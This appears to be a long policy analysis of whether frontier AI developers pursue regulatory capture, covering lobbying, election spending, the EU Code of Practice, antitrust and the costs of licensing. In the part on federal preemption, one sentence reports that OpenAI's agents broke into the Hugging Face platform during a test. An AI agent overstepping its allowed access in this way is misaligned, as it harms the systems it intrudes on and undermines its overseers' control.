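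Businesses cited their own work in about half of their comments, and the differences between types of organisation were not statistically reliable. Of the 779 commenters, 38 prolific ones produced 55 per cent of the self-citation, and these included 13 civil society organisations and ten businesses. Preprints, which had not been through peer review, made up 64 per cent of businesses' citations to their own research, compared with 38.5 per cent for universities. Tran and colleagues treat this comparison as exploratory, and it covers only 117 business citations.

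The study found little support for the idea that public comments alone are a means of information capture. That conclusion is reasonable for comments, but it is weak evidence about frontier developers, because the business category also includes all the other companies that commented. A count of citations also can't detect information that a company withholds, and a company with good private access to an agency has less need to write a persuasive public comment.

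A citation also does not show that an agency changed its mind. Many of the 40 proceedings have not produced a regulation, so Tran and colleagues could not measure influence. The earlier research they review is mixed. Some studies found that businesses have disproportionate influence on final rules. Another study, of 854 federal rules, found that about two-thirds of agencies' references to comments came with no change to the binding text.

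### Paying for research

Research funding is a slower form of influence. A company pays for a laboratory or a professorship, or gives researchers access to its computers. The researchers then spend more time on questions that suit the company, and officials later rely on the results. This can happen without any researcher being dishonest. The former congressional staffer told Wei and colleagues that companies can simply support people who already agree with them. Researchers who study large models may also depend on a developer for computing power that their universities cannot afford.

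Google, Microsoft, Anthropic and OpenAI help pay for the AI Safety Fund, which gives grants for research on evaluating dangerous models, and Meta has funded academic work on new tests. This funding is easy to document, but its effect on policy is much harder to establish. A grant may produce a test that a regulator later uses against the company that funded it. To show capture, a critic would have to identify questions that researchers neglected because of the funding and a rule that was weaker as a result.

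### The charge that "AI safety" is a way to avoid regulation

*Anti-Regulatory AI* (Yew and Judge, 2025) argues that companies use protective technologies to reduce their legal burden. One way is avoidance, in which a technical design takes an activity outside the scope of an existing rule. The paper's examples include federated learning, in which a model learns from data that stays on users' own devices. In 2021 Google told the European Commission that such methods should have priority, and that developers who used them might be unable to give regulators the direct access to datasets that the draft AI Act required.

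Yew and Judge call the second way "change", because it affects rules that do not exist yet, and they apply the idea to safety evaluations. Companies say evaluations are rigorous enough to support voluntary promises about when a model needs stronger safeguards, but that the science is too young to support binding law. In 2024 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, responded to SB 1047, a stricter Californian bill that preceded SB 53. He wrote that the immaturity of the science was "a reason not to legislate too prescriptively, too early". If legislators accept both claims, they will pay for more research and leave the companies to regulate themselves in the meantime.

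Several events fit this argument. California's legislature narrowed SB 1047 after Anthropic proposed changes, although Governor Newsom then vetoed the bill. Google asked for the AI Act to exclude open-source software, and the final version exempts many open-source systems, but many open-source developers outside the large companies wanted that exemption too. Yew and Judge also point out that the UK's AI Security Institute often does not publish its test results or reveal whether companies acted on them, so outsiders have little way to judge how useful the tests are.

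Other evidence counts against a strong version of the claim. In the news articles Birhane studied, companies and their allies mostly opposed regulation on economic grounds, and appealed to self-regulation much less often. If Abiri is right that governments have weakened oversight because they want to win a race, talk of safety would hinder deregulation rather than help it. Amodei may also have been right about the science in 2024. A law that requires an unreliable test can let dangerous models through and delay safe ones.

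The same evaluations also make strict regulation possible. The NSA would need tests to review a model for dangerous hacking abilities, and government evaluators under the SAFE AI Act would need them to decide whether to recommend blocking one. Yew and Judge accept that these technologies may provide real protection. They explain convincingly how companies have sometimes used the immaturity of safety science, but they do not show that safety research as a whole has weakened the rules. One way to test a company's motives would be to see whether it still objects when a legislature proposes to require an evaluation that the company already runs and describes as reliable.

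### Moving staff and paying their salaries

Someone who moves between a company and a government brings knowledge, contacts and habits of thought. A former official, for example, knows whom to call and which arguments work. Wei's interviewees disagreed about how much such moves mattered for AI in early 2024. Some did not see a major problem yet, while others expected one when binding rules made former officials more valuable.

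Two experts brought up Cédric O, a former French minister for digital affairs who became a shareholder and adviser at the French developer Mistral. He lobbied for a provision in the AI Act that would have exempted the company from certain requirements. The final Act still imposed duties on general-purpose models, though lighter ones on many open-source models. Another expert recalled that a top aide to Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, had become a policy executive at Microsoft, which was later the only company with two representatives at Schumer's first forum on AI. Both companies gained access, but these cases don't show what it achieved.

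Staff have also moved in both directions between developers and the government bodies that test their models. Paul Christiano, a former OpenAI researcher, became head of AI safety at the US AI Safety Institute (renamed CAISI in 2025) in 2024. Elizabeth Kelly, the institute's first director, left in early 2025 and later joined Anthropic. The British institute recruited its chief scientist, Geoffrey Irving, from Google DeepMind and its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, from OpenAI. It has presented its recruits from leading developers as a strength, since few people elsewhere know how to test their models.

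None of these moves is evidence that anyone altered a finding. An outsider could look for bias by comparing how an institute treated a senior official's former employer with how it treated other developers. But they would need the test results, the institute's advice and a record of who stepped aside from which decisions, and the institutes do not publish all of this.

Outside funders can also pay for people who work in government. One of Wei's experts said that some public roles would stay empty without this money. The former staffer thought that technical specialists in congressional offices made the most extreme forms of regulation less likely. The specialists may have been protecting the industry, or they may have recognised bad drafting.

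Philanthropic funding of government AI staff has caused a separate dispute. In 2023 Politico reported that the Horizon Institute for Public Service was funding AI fellows in congressional offices and federal agencies. Its largest backer was Open Philanthropy, a foundation whose main donor, the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, had also invested in Anthropic. Critics argued that the fellows drew Congress's attention towards speculative catastrophes and licensing, which could help the leading developers. Horizon says it takes no stance on policy and that its funders do not direct the fellows' work.

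Scholars define regulatory capture as influence by the regulated industry, so a foundation that changes policy because it fears a catastrophe has not captured a regulator. The distinction is less clear if the foundation has invested in a developer, but the investment does not prove a commercial motive. Many of the industry's critics also depend on philanthropy. Birhane's laboratory, for example, has grants from the MacArthur Foundation and from organisations linked to the eBay founder Pierre Omidyar. Disclosure of funding helps readers judge all of this work, provided they are just as suspicious of conclusions they like.

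### Writing the standard: the EU Code of Practice

Legislators often leave the details of a technical law to a later standard. The law might require a developer to "assess systemic risks", and the standard then lists the risks, the tests and the records to keep. Large companies can send specialists to every drafting meeting, while a charity may have one person covering several laws. If a company persuades the drafters to make a test optional, developers have to do less to comply, even though the text of the law hasn't changed.

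The EU AI Act's duties for general-purpose models took effect in August 2025, and the Commission organised a Code of Practice to explain how developers could meet them. Signing is voluntary, but companies can demonstrate compliance by following the code. Drafting began in September 2024 with nearly 1,000 participants from companies, universities, civil society and elsewhere. Independent experts chaired the working groups, wrote the text and published drafts in November, December and March. The final version appeared on 10 July 2025, more than two months after the Act's deadline.

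All participants could submit written comments and attend general meetings. Companies that developed general-purpose models were also invited to separate workshops with the chairs. Two campaign groups, Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, alleged that this gave large technology companies privileged access. Industry also accounted for 77 per cent of the registered meetings on AI that senior members of the Commission held in 2023, according to a figure that one of Wei's experts cited.

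The Commission justified the workshops by saying that the drafters needed to hear directly from model developers, who would have to apply the code. It also promised to share minutes of the workshops with the other participants. Minutes let outsiders see which subjects came up, but they do not give a civil society group the chance to answer a company's claim before the chairs act on it.

The most disputed change concerned fundamental rights. The first draft included large-scale discrimination in its main list of systemic risks. By the third draft, discrimination had moved to a list of additional risks that developers could consider. Birhane and colleagues repeat the critics' claim that the drafters weakened the code at each stage until protections for human rights became optional.

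The final version is somewhat stronger than that description suggests. Signatories must always assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; and loss of human control over a model. They must also consider possible threats to fundamental rights when they look for other systemic risks, but the developer is the first to judge whether such a threat counts as a systemic risk.

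There was also a legal argument for the change. The AI Act defines a systemic risk as one specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models, and much weaker models can discriminate too. The critics could answer that the same definition expressly mentions harm to fundamental rights. Industry also did not get everything it wanted. Meta refused to sign the final code and claimed that it went far beyond the Act, while OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft signed.

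The case for capture is incomplete by Carpenter and Moss's test. Companies had additional access, they lobbied for lighter duties, and one important duty became weaker between drafts. But the case lacks evidence that the chairs weakened it because of the lobbying rather than because of their reading of the Act. Outsiders could judge this from a record of each proposed change, who proposed it, and why the chairs accepted or rejected it.

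## What regulation have the large AI developers asked for?

### Licensing in Washington, lighter duties in Brussels

On 16 May 2023 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, asked a US Senate subcommittee to create an agency that would license AI development above a certain level of capability and could revoke licences. He said the rules should not burden smaller companies or open-source projects. IBM's witness at the same hearing saw no need for a new agency. Later that month Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, also called for licences for the most capable models. Google told the Commerce Department in June that existing regulators should each handle AI in their own sector. In July Dario Amodei of Anthropic testified in favour of a "testing and auditing regime" and more research on measurement (*Dario Amodei's AI Cartel*, The American Conservative).

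Meanwhile, OpenAI had been trying to lighten the EU AI Act, which was much closer to passing. In September 2022 it sent a paper to the European officials who were negotiating the Act, as Time magazine revealed in June 2023. The paper argued that a general-purpose system such as GPT-3 was not high-risk in itself, although customers might put it to high-risk uses. The high-risk label would have brought strict legal duties, and the final Act does not apply it to general-purpose models automatically.

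The two requests are compatible, since a company can want licences for future models that might cause a catastrophe and light duties for the products it already sells. But Congress showed little sign of creating the American agency, so supporting it placed no burden on OpenAI in the short run, whereas the European duties were already in a draft law. In March 2025 OpenAI offered to cooperate with the US government in exchange for regulatory relief (Exame, *OpenAI, Anthropic e Nvidia batem recordes de gastos com lobby nos EUA*, 2026). Two months later Altman told another Senate committee that requiring government approval before a release would be disastrous.

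### State bills and federal preemption

California's SB 1047 divided the companies in August 2024. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it, and OpenAI said Congress should deal with the risks the bill covered. Anthropic, which had obtained many of the amendments it wanted, told Governor Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. Elon Musk, who owned the developer xAI, supported the bill.

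A year later Anthropic endorsed SB 53. It was the only major AI company to do so publicly, according to The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*, and OpenAI said only after the bill passed that it could "live with it". While the bill was pending, OpenAI had asked Newsom to treat developers as compliant if they had signed the EU's code or a safety agreement with a federal agency. That would have spared OpenAI duplicate work, but also let a voluntary agreement substitute for compliance with a state law.

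Anthropic was initially less supportive of New York's RAISE Act. In June 2025 its co-founder Jack Clark criticised the bill as too broad and warned that large fines for technical breaches could endanger smaller companies. After Governor Kathy Hochul secured amendments that brought the bill close to California's SB 53, Anthropic and OpenAI both welcomed it and also called for a federal law.

The companies disagree most sharply about whether federal law should preempt state AI laws. The Financial Times reported that in 2025 lobbyists for Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft pressed the Senate for a ten-year ban on state AI laws. Anthropic opposed the ban, and the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it from a budget bill. The Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group whose members include Google and Meta, later estimated that preemption would save the federal government about $600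 billion through 2035, including roughly $561 billion in extra tax revenue from faster adoption of AI. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) notes that the estimate depends on the group's assumptions about adoption and productivity.

In June 2026 OpenAI still wanted only federal regulation, according to the Los Angeles Times' *I got crushed* (2026), while Anthropic supported stricter rules and the states that had passed them. OpenAI's position had shifted by 9 September, two months after its agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face during a test. That day its chief global affairs officer, Chris Lehane, called for mandatory national safety rules. *What the AI Panic Is Actually About*, a hostile account from Malone News, acknowledges that he also endorsed four pending Californian bills.

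OpenAI's lobbyists were also backing parts of the FRONTIER Act, according to the opinion newsletter Amuse on X. The bill's heaviest duty, an assessment by an independent verification organisation, would apply only to developers with revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion of AI spending over three years. OpenAI was therefore supporting a burden that a new competitor would escape. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports, citing Trahan's office, that the original bill would also have replaced the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois with federal rules. That could be worth more to a large developer than the assessments would cost. Trahan's revision lets stricter state laws survive. If OpenAI now withdraws its support, replacing those laws was probably its main reason for backing the bill.

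Amodei has asked for more than any other head of a large developer. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, an essay of June 2026, he proposed mandatory tests for dangers such as biological weapons and loss of control, and said the government should be able to block models that failed. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) immediately predicted that critics would accuse him of trying to lock in Anthropic's dominance. On 30 November he extended the proposal to cover training and companies' internal use of models. He also wanted federal law to set a minimum that states could exceed, according to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*.

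Nvidia mainly sells chips to developers, and export controls have mattered more to it than rules on testing models. Lau and colleagues recount that after months of lobbying by Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, the Trump administration agreed in December 2025 to let the company sell its H200 chips to approved Chinese customers.

### Lobbying and election spending

Anthropic first registered to lobby in 2023 and spent at least $50,000 in the third quarter of that year, according to Axios' *Tech lobbying watch* (2023). In the same quarter of 2026, Anthropic reported spending $2.11 million, OpenAI $1.53 million and Nvidia $2.15 million. All three figures were company records, but Nvidia's is not strictly comparable because it uses a different legal definition of lobbying. Nvidia's annual spending rose from $640,000 in 2024 to $6 million in 2025, according to Infobae's *OpenAI, Anthropic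 y Nvidia gastaron USD 7,5 millones en lobby en Washington* (2026).

Anthropic spent $3.53 million on US lobbying in the first half of 2026, almost three times as much as a year earlier, and OpenAI spent $2.22 million, almost twice as much, according to Financial Times figures in Fakti's *AI firms spend record amounts on lobbying in US*. By the end of the third quarter, Anthropic's total for the year was $5.64 million and OpenAI's was $3.75 million. Google and Microsoft have spent at this level for years. Google regularly spends more than $3 million a quarter, and Microsoft has spent at least $2 million every quarter since 2021, as UA.News' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia set US lobbying spending records* reports.

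Lobbying reports name the subjects a company discussed but usually not what it wanted. OpenAI's report for the third quarter, for example, lists AI safety oversight and antitrust protection for companies that share information. The first entry doesn't show whether OpenAI asked for more oversight or less.

Election spending is further evidence of the developers' positions. Leading the Future, the first large AI network of super PACs (committees that can raise and spend unlimited sums on federal elections), launched in August 2025. It raised $125 million from donors including OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and the venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, and wants light federal rules in place of state ones. Its rival, Public First, supports stricter oversight. Its political group had raised $80 million, half of it from Anthropic, according to Scripps News' *AI interest groups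 pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election*. OpenAI and Anthropic both say they are independent of the networks. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that Anthropic also barred the use of some of its money in elections. Meta set up its own super PACs for state elections.

Public First spent more than $63 million on the midterms by its own count, and Leading the Future at least $54 million, according to NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*. Not all the money opposes regulation, then, contrary to what one safety advocate told Infobae. But the networks' figures leave out much of what their donors gave. Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler's *Dems made Big Tech a foil* reports that Andreessen and Horowitz contributed $116 million over the whole election cycle and the Brockmans $50 million, mainly to Republicans.

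The networks fought hardest over Alex Bores, the New York legislator behind the RAISE Act. He lost a Democratic congressional primary in which Leading the Future spent $8 million against him and Public First spent $15 million in his favour. Elsewhere, Leading the Future often supported candidates in safe seats, so the election of 41 of its 48 candidates is little evidence of its influence. Ten of Public First's 17 candidates won. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) found that most of the money AI and cryptocurrency groups spent on competitive races went to losing candidates.

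Voters could have learned little about the networks' views on AI from some of the advertisements. *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs* (Koltai, 2026) describes one that praised a Utah Democrat for fighting Trump's MAGA movement and another that promoted a Texas Republican as a "MAGA warrior". The advertisements may have been aimed at other legislators. Sacha Haworth, who runs the Tech Oversight Project, a campaign group, argued that Leading the Future wanted to intimidate legislators out of regulating the industry, according to the Daily Caller News Foundation's *So Much For 'Leading The Future'*. If she is right, the defeat of Bores could have influenced members of Congress whom the network never opposed, an effect that a count of wins would miss.

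### Sacks's charge and Anthropic's replies

In October 2025 David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was then President Trump's AI adviser, accused Anthropic of a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". He said the company was to blame for a frenzy of state regulation that was damaging startups. Clark called the attack perplexing. He said Anthropic would have preferred a federal standard and had supported SB 53 because Congress had not produced one. Amodei said in a public statement that the law exempted companies with revenue below $500 million and that startups were among Anthropic's most important customers.

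The exemption is a good answer to the charge about SB 53. Clark gave another reason for supporting transparency, which was to avoid the kind of restrictive reaction he believed had held back nuclear power. That motive is partly commercial, and he stated it openly, but heading off strict rules is different from shutting out rivals.

By August 2026 Sacks was attacking a plan for an oversight body modelled on FINRA, the private organisation that regulates American stockbrokers under government supervision. He said that Amodei and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, were behind it. Freedom Bunker's *The Man Who Saw Through Anthropic Before The Rest Of The World* (2026) quotes him calling it a "DMV for AI", after the offices where Americans queue for driving licences, and predicting "pure regulatory capture".

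Amodei published an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, on 12 September, and Altman agreed with its call to slow down. Sacks told them the next day to "go ahead". Townhall's *David Sacks Just Called Big AI's Bluff* (2026) records his argument that Anthropic and OpenAI already had a duopoly at the frontier and needed nobody's permission to slow down. He accused them of wanting to suspend antitrust law, replace product liability with regulatory approval, and have evaluators with ties to Anthropic police their competitors. He said they would earn goodwill if they slowed down without demanding their preferred rules, and that otherwise it would be "just another bid for regulatory capture".

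Anthropic has since done some of what Sacks suggested. In the second part of his essay, on 30 November, Amodei announced that the company had delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, until January. It had also stopped using each newly trained frontier model to develop its successor during the new model's first 14 days, except in safety work. Anthropic had also paused releases of new frontier models until it became better at detecting misuse, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). Amodei called these steps experiments, so the company can drop them.

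He also answered the point about liability, writing that a company that complied with the AI rules should still have to pay for harm caused by its negligence, according to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026). Anthropic would gain less from official approval on those terms than Sacks supposed.

### Coordinated pacing and antitrust law

In his September essay, Amodei proposed that companies accept embedded evaluators, that industry and democratic governments jointly control the pace of AI development, and that the United States seek to cooperate with China on safety while keeping its export controls. He thought regulation was the best way to set the pace because it would also bind companies unwilling to cooperate.

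Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes the underlying problem. Suppose two developers each value a shared slowdown at 3, a shared race at 2, racing while the other slows at 4, and slowing while the other races at 1. Each gains one point by racing, whatever its rival does, so both race and get 2, although both would prefer 3. Sacks's advice to slow down voluntarily assumes different payoffs. He reasoned that customers and courts punish companies whose models misbehave, so caution may benefit even a company that acts alone.

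If the developers made a private agreement instead, they could break the law. Section 1 of the Sherman Act prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts treat some agreements between competitors, such as those to fix prices or restrict output, as illegal "per se", without asking whether they had good effects. They judge most others under the "rule of reason", by weighing harm to competition against benefits to it. A promise by Anthropic and OpenAI to delay their next models might look like a restriction on output. Felstead warns in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (2026) that antitrust law might prevent a coordinated pause, and in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) that it could deter even joint safety testing.

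An article in Lawfare proposes that the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission announce that they will judge good-faith safety research under the rule of reason. This would help joint testing more than it would help a pause. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), engineers defended a ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would lead to unsafe buildings. The Supreme Court rejected the argument because the rule of reason does not allow a defence that competition itself is dangerous. Developers who defended an agreement to slow down by saying that racing is dangerous would be making a similar argument.

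Amodei wanted the US government to "mediate or at least enable" the companies' discussions for antitrust reasons, according to a column by Erick Erickson in Townhall. Erickson, who said that Anthropic's model Claude had written most of the column, treated this as the strongest evidence for Sacks's case. But a lawyer would also advise a company with honest intentions to ask for official involvement. That involvement might not protect the companies from antitrust liability. In *United States v. Socony-Vacuum Oil* (1940), the Supreme Court held that oil companies could not excuse price-fixing by showing that federal officials had known about and gone along with it. The developers would be safer with an exemption from Congress.

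Sacks told the companies to stop pretending that antitrust law stood in their way, but in the same post he said the easiest course was for them to "agree not to build" superintelligence. The Sherman Act covers such agreements. The companies could each decide separately to slow down, as Anthropic has done, or they could ask Congress to slow all of them. Antitrust law generally protects joint lobbying, even when its purpose is to hurt a competitor. The Supreme Court established this in 1961, in a case about railways that had campaigned for laws against truckers. Antitrust law therefore offers little defence against companies that persuade legislators to create the same restrictions as a private cartel would.

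The American Conservative argues that coordinated pacing would create a cartel, because established companies could bear the new rules and newcomers could not. The leaders might also save money on training while still selling their existing models. But Amodei's most specific proposal is that a company wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to help build its successor, and the company could still sell the model in the meantime. The effect on competition would depend on who had to wait. If a leader is 120 days ahead and loses 75 days to a rule that does not yet cover its follower, the lead shrinks to 45 days. If the rule delays both equally, the lead stays at 120 days and the leader has less reason to fear being overtaken. Amodei would limit the law to frontier companies, so the definition of a frontier company would affect competition as well as safety.

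### What a company's support proves

A company's endorsement of a rule is weak evidence of its motive, because companies with different motives can endorse the same rule. Suppose a company that wanted to shut out rivals had a 60 per cent chance of endorsing SB 53, and a company that sincerely feared a catastrophe had an 80 per cent chance. Someone who began by thinking the two motives equally likely should, after the endorsement, put the probability of sincere concern at 0.8 / (0.8 + 0.6), or about 57 per cent. These probabilities are invented, but any two similar numbers would give a similarly weak result. Behaviour that is likely under one motive and unlikely under the other would be better evidence.

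A company that wants regulation to keep out competitors should resist duties that fall mainly on itself and welcome those that fall on rivals. Anthropic's acceptance of liability counts against that motive. Its position on open models, which anyone can download and modify, is a harder test because Anthropic sells closed ones. The Washington Examiner opinion article *Anthropic Armageddon* treats restrictions on open models as the first pillar of Amodei's plan for regulatory capture. If Anthropic supported limits on open models that were no more dangerous than its own, self-interest would be the better explanation.

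If a company supports regulation to head off a stricter law, its support should appear when that law becomes likely and fade when the threat passes. Lehane's call for regulation came six days after Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced a bill to ban superintelligence. It also came soon after the Hugging Face break-in, which could have frightened OpenAI's leaders into changing their minds. Timing could distinguish the two explanations only if the political pressure eased and OpenAI had to decide whether to keep asking for binding rules.

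Companies' private requests are usually more informative than their speeches, as OpenAI's paper to European officials showed. If legislators published the amendments each company proposes, a company that praises independent testing in public but asks for more exemptions in private would have to explain the difference.

Amodei was already asking for tests and audits in 2023, when Anthropic was much smaller and had more to lose from a barrier to entry. In *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns*, Albergotti (2025) drew on long experience of corporate claims to conclude that Amodei and Clark "aren't faking it". That is a reporter's judgement, but it fits the record better than the theory that they invented the danger as a sales tactic.

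A developer can sincerely support a bad rule. In *Dario's Treebeard Problem*, Ojha believes that Amodei is earnest, but also that Anthropic benefits when people see AI as too dangerous for small teams to build. A founder who thinks his company is the most careful may easily conclude that rules that suit it are best for everyone.

### Using the charge of capture to defeat a rule

Companies can also accuse their rivals of capture to avoid regulation, a tactic sometimes called reverse regulatory capture. The accusation can appeal both to people who distrust large companies and to people who distrust government, and the accuser doesn't have to argue that AI is safe. In October 2023 Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, accused Altman, Hassabis and Amodei of trying to capture AI regulation. Meta was giving away open models at the time and stood to lose from restrictions on them. Andreessen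 Horowitz, which helps fund Leading the Future, also invests in AI companies that would benefit from lighter rules.

If such a campaign succeeds, it can result in capture that weakens regulation, but proving this requires the same evidence of intent as any other case of capture. Sacks and LeCun may sincerely believe what they say, and a critic with money at stake can still be right that a rule would entrench large companies.

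The remedy a critic proposes shows more about what they object to than the accusation does. A critic mainly worried about competition should be willing to fix a rule. Amuse on X, for instance, wants Congress to publish the waiting times for assessments and let developers carry valid results from one assessor to another. Sacks would rely on product liability, which is a real alternative but doesn't let anyone stop a dangerous release in advance. A critic who rejects every version of a rule probably objects to regulation itself.

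Some objections to Amodei's plans would rule out almost any law. Sacks complained that evaluators would police companies that aren't at the frontier. Brivael Le Pogam, a co-founder of the AI video startup Argil, complained that rules aimed only at frontier developers would let the incumbents write them and shut out newcomers. If covering smaller companies and exempting them are both evidence of capture, no threshold could be evidence against it.

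## Would mandatory review keep new competitors out?

Supporters of licensing for frontier AI often accept that it could protect established companies. They think a few future models might do so much damage that the public should accept the risk to competition and try to limit it. Critics reply that licensing would reduce competition without stopping the dangerous models.

### The case for a licence

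Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues (2023), in *Frontier AI Regulation*, describe three problems that ordinary enforcement handles badly. Dangerous abilities can appear in a new model without its developer expecting or noticing them. Once a model is widely available, its developer can't reliably prevent misuse. Other people can soon steal, copy or reproduce the model without its safeguards. Fines come only after a violation, so Anderljung and colleagues suggest requiring a licence to deploy a frontier model widely. They would also consider requiring one for development, because a model can leak or cause harm inside the company before release.

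They would reserve licensing for the most dangerous activities, and thought it could be too burdensome for the models of 2023. They also argue that review could help many small companies, because firms that build products on a model have less to worry about if its developer has already dealt with its dangers. This helps a startup that rents access to someone else's model, but not one that wants to train a competing model.

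Several of the 24 contributors worked for OpenAI, Google DeepMind or Microsoft, which is a possible conflict of interest, but the group lists regulatory capture and the centralisation of power among the risks of its own proposal. To limit these risks, it suggests subsidies for smaller developers and powers to stop licensed companies from abusing their dominance.

### The objections

Guha, Lawrence and colleagues (2024), in *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem*, doubt that a regulator could write good standards for a licence. Crash tests work because they imitate common accidents, but nobody knows all the uses of a general-purpose model when it is new, and developers often change it later. Licensing could also concentrate the market in a few large companies, and very demanding requirements could amount to a partial ban. *The AI Regulatory Alignment Problem* (2023), a Stanford HAI policy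 brief from the same project, preferred incident reports and outside audits under government oversight.

The objection about standards is weaker against a review that looks for particular dangers. NSA staff could test whether a model helps with cyberattacks or biological weapons without knowing what customers will use it for. They would still have to decide what counts as a single product and how much danger is too much. *An FDA for AI?* (Carpenter and Ezell, 2024) argues for similar reasons that simply copying American drug approval would suit frontier AI badly.

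The computer scientists Kapoor and Narayanan (2023) argue in *Licensing is neither feasible nor effective for addressing AI risks* that governments could not enforce a licence for long, because malicious developers would ignore it and training a model of any given ability keeps getting cheaper. Their example was Falcon, then one of the best open language models, which needed 384 chips for 60 days, at a cost they put below $1 million. Governments would have to watch data centres ever more closely, and would gain a few years at most. In the meantime, a handful of licensed companies would supply everyone, so one security flaw could affect thousands of products.

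Licensing could keep some developers out even if governments can't enforce it against others. A startup with investors and American customers would obey the law, while a criminal group or a foreign laboratory might not. The public would then lose competition and still face the danger. This argument against licensing is less convincing for models that only a very large data centre can train, because governments can find such data centres more easily. Delaying dangerous models by a few years could also be valuable if people used the time to prepare defences.

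Ball opposes a central regulator for a different reason. He notes that technology companies have rarely lobbied for regulatory barriers against competitors in recent decades. He worries at least as much about lawyers, doctors, teachers and media companies, whose work AI may replace. A single regulator would give them one place to seek restrictions, such as a rule that a licensed professional must check a model's output. This would make licensing more harmful than it seems when only developers are considered, though it would not be regulatory capture in the usual sense, because the AI industry would be the victim.

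### What a fixed cost does to companies of different sizes

The American Enterprise Institute commentary *White House AI Vetting Proposal Is Bad Policy* argues that OpenAI and Anthropic can absorb the cost of pre-release checks much more easily than startups can. The size of the difference depends on how much of the cost is fixed.

If each developer under review spent $20 million a year on staff, security, paperwork and outside tests, the cost would be 0.03 per cent of revenue for a company with sales of $65 billion, 3.3 per cent for one with $600 million and 20 per cent for one with $100 million. The gap would narrow but remain wide if companies instead paid $5 million per model, and the largest released ten models while the smallest released one. The largest would then pay 0.08 per cent of its revenue and the smallest 5 per cent.

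The obvious remedy is to exempt companies with revenue below a threshold. If the threshold is $500 million, the figure California uses for most of its duties, the smallest company in the example pays nothing, but the heaviest burden then falls on companies just above the line. The last column of the table shows an alternative in which a company pays 4 per cent of its revenue above $500 million, up to the full $20 million.

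| Annual revenue | No exemption | Exemption below $500 million | Gradual increase above $500 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| $65 billion | 0.03% | 0.03% | 0.03% |
| $600 million | 3.3% | 3.3% | 0.7% |
| $501 million | 4.0% | 4.0% | Less than 0.01% |
| $499 million | 4.0% | 0% | 0% |
| $100 million | 20% | 0% | 0% |

A sharp threshold can discourage growth. A company that keeps 20 cents of every dollar as profit earns about $100 million on revenue of $499 million. If its revenue grows to $501 million, its profit falls to about $80 million because it has to pay for review. It would need revenue of about $599 million to earn as much as before. A charge that rises gradually with revenue avoids this drop in profit, but it doesn't make the tests cheaper. Taxpayers, or larger developers through a levy, would have to pay the other $16 million for the company with revenue of $600 million.

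Vague rules can also be expensive to comply with. *From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) recommends that regulators begin mainly with broad principles, because detailed rules would soon become outdated. It assumes that frontier developers can handle the uncertainty. That assumption is reasonable for a company with a large legal department, but a new competitor may need a precise rule to know whether its model will pass.

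### Revenue and computing power as thresholds

Revenue shows whether a company can afford a review, but not whether its model is dangerous. Guha and colleagues point out that OpenAI was relatively obscure before it released ChatGPT. A law that covered only companies with large sales or many users could miss the next developer like it.

A threshold based on computing power tracks the danger more closely. Anderljung and colleagues add that it tracks ability to pay, because computing power is expensive. A startup with revenue of $100 million might raise enough from investors to spend $500 million training a model. Review would then add 4 per cent to its training bill, and the cost of training would keep out far more competitors than the cost of review.

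The comparison changes as training gets cheaper. Ball expects the cost of any given capability to fall about tenfold within a year. At that rate, another developer could train an equally capable model for $50 million after one year, or for $5 million after two. The same $20 million review would add 40 per cent to the cost after one year and 400 per cent after two.

Whether those later developers need a review depends on why the government reviews models. If the main danger is surprise, officials can concentrate on the newest abilities and raise the threshold as society learns to deal with the older ones. If an ability remains dangerous no matter how many companies have it, the threshold has to fall as training becomes more efficient. Anderljung and colleagues consider a threshold that falls automatically. It would catch more of the dangerous models, but it would also subject many more small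 developers to review.

The International Center for Law & Economics, a research organisation, wants agencies to estimate how an AI rule would affect market entry before they adopt it, and wants such rules to expire unless renewed. If a rule applies above a computing threshold, a useful estimate would cover the companies likely to cross it in two or three years as well as those above it today.

### When delay changes who comes first

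Epoch AI, which tracks progress in AI, found that the lead in capability changed hands after a median of about seven weeks. A 30-day review would take up about three-fifths of a typical lead, and a 60-day review would outlast it. But a review would make the leader lose its place only if its closest rival had a shorter wait.

If an entrant finishes a model on 1 March, an incumbent finishes a similar one on 22 March, and both reviews take 30 days, the entrant releases its model on 31 March and the incumbent on 21 April. If both reviews take 60 days, the gap is still 21 days. Equal delays preserve the entrant's lead, but they cost the entrant more if the incumbent has an older model to sell in the meantime.

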